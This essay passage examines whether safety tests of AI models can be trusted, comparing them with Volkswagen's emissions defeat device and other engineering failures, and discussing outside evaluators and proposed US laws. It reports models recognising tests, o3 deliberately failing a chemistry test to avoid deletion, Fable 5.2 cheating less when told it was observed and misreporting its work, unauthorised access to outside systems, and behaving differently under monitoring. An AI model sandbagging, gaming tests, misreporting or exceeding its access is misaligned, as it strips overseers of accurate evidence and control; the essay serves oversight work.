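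A clean car and a Volkswagen would both pass the laboratory test, so a pass was no evidence that a car was clean on the road. Repeating the test would not have helped, and neither would a stricter limit that the cars could meet with their emissions controls fully on.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the deception only when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

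Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for documents, witnesses and the code itself. An AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and no single line of code produces the behaviour. The cars also detected tests from a few fixed signals, whereas a language model can use anything it reads.

### AI systems that recognise a test

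Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In the other interactions, it may not have been considering whether it was being tested. Still, testers who discarded only the runs in which a model mentioned a test would probably keep many runs in which it had recognised the test without saying so.

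Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes how the system behaves, and in some systems it does. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note implying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail. Testers call this sandbagging, and it can hide a dangerous skill.

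A model can also hide bad conduct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, describes giving two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
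| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An obvious test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. If the model sometimes recognised the test even without the line, its rate in real use could be higher than 34%. The line had barely changed the earlier version's behaviour, so that version's record was a poor guide to the new one, just as the Therac-20's record was a poor guide to the Therac-25. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

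Hsu and Arnesen's results seem to conflict with this, because telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. The models' performance depended instead on what they thought the test was for. Telling them the true purpose changed their performance substantially, and telling them a false one changed it in the opposite direction. The line about a benchmark of agent behaviour also hinted at the test's purpose, which may explain some of the line's effect on Fable 5.2.

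Evaluation awareness can make a good test nearly useless. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. This would weaken the inspector's strong test in the earlier example as much as explaining away four out of five failures did. A model that passed would have only a 55% chance of being safe. If the model recognises each test independently of the others, passing ten tests raises that chance to about 88%. If all ten tests have the same giveaway, passing them all is little better evidence of safety than passing one.

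Even the independent case may be too optimistic. A model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that it isn't being tested would also behave well in many of the tests it doesn't recognise.

Better test results from newer models are hard to interpret. They could come from better training or from the models recognising the test, and these explanations predict very different behaviour in real use. After the Mythos 5 incident, newer models did better in the same kind of scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about which explanation was right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

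The incident also shows the opposite mistake, in which a model assumes real people are part of a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Testers can try to make a test indistinguishable from real work, for instance by building it from real users' tasks. This works well for everyday failures but less well for rare and dangerous ones, because ordinary tasks seldom offer a chance to cause a disaster, and adding one may let the system recognize the test.

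The nearest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on the road is monitoring models in real use. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the weakening had been faster than they had expected. Models also sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

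### Why AI may be easier to check

AI developers have some advantages that the makers of aircraft and drugs did not, most obviously that tests are cheap to repeat. A developer can run a model millions of times without risking a crew or a patient. By the rule of three, 3 million independent runs without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million. However, if people gave the model a billion tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and long tasks can be expensive to run.

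Researchers with access to a model's internals could check whether a good test result is evidence of alignment. Grünenthal could have learned that its mice were absorbing little thalidomide by measuring the drug in their blood. Similarly, researchers might look inside a model for signs that it had recognised a test, or suppress that recognition and run the test again. O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators the access they would need to do this. A blood test for a known drug is reliable, but researchers may miss the relevant pattern in a model or alter something else when they suppress it.

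Small failures may also appear long before a disaster, and AI developers can search for them on a scale no aviation regulator could match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and the company's own model, Claude, reviewed those. The search found four known cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and no others as serious.

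This is good evidence that similar incidents were rare in those records. But an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Using Claude to review Claude's conduct also risks a shared blind spot. Early warnings help only if people act on them, and NASA did not act on the warnings about its O-rings. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic may never give an early warning.

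Developers can also correct a model after release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw every copy within hours, whereas the FAA took more than four months to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model for others to download. A later correction also cannot recover a stolen secret or undo other permanent harm.

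Correction can also hide a problem without removing it. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the tests that peralice and colleagues built to tempt models into cheating. Yet it seemed to misreport its work and exploit weak scoring systems about as often as another recent Anthropic model. This evidence is also tentative, but it is what we would expect if training mainly removed the kinds of cheating that are easy to spot.

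### Who tests the models and who can stop a release

Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, and they can lose a lot of money if a model fails those tests. OpenAI nevertheless shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI stopped because of a bad result, which Merck, NASA and the staff at Macondo had failed to do.

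The decision is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it does not show how many unsafe models would pass them. A developer can also retrain a model that fails and test it again. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the retraining process and using them only for the final decision.

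According to O'Brien, outside evaluators have usually had too little time and access to test models rigorously. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and will be able to read models' unedited reasoning (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors.

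These terms remove some of the pressures that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, controls what its report concludes, and will disclose any request for access that OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research may also publish the limits of its work. But OpenAI still chose the groups. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

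Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even with that access, evaluators would need the right to report doubts to someone who can stop a release, since Boeing's authorized representatives were employees and their doubts still did not reach the FAA.

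No US federal regulator yet has that power over AI models in general. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

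Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on the AI developer, as US drug law put it on the company seeking to sell thalidomide. A regulator could then refuse approval if the developer had not shown that its model behaved the same way outside tests as it did in them.

The history of approval rules also suggests how this could go wrong. A regulator with too few experts would probably have to delegate checks to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing. If it accepted tests that models could recognise as tests, people might trust its approval more than the developer's own word, with little more evidence to justify that trust. Strict rules could also keep useful systems from people who would benefit. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then companies would probably want to release models several versions newer than those in use today.
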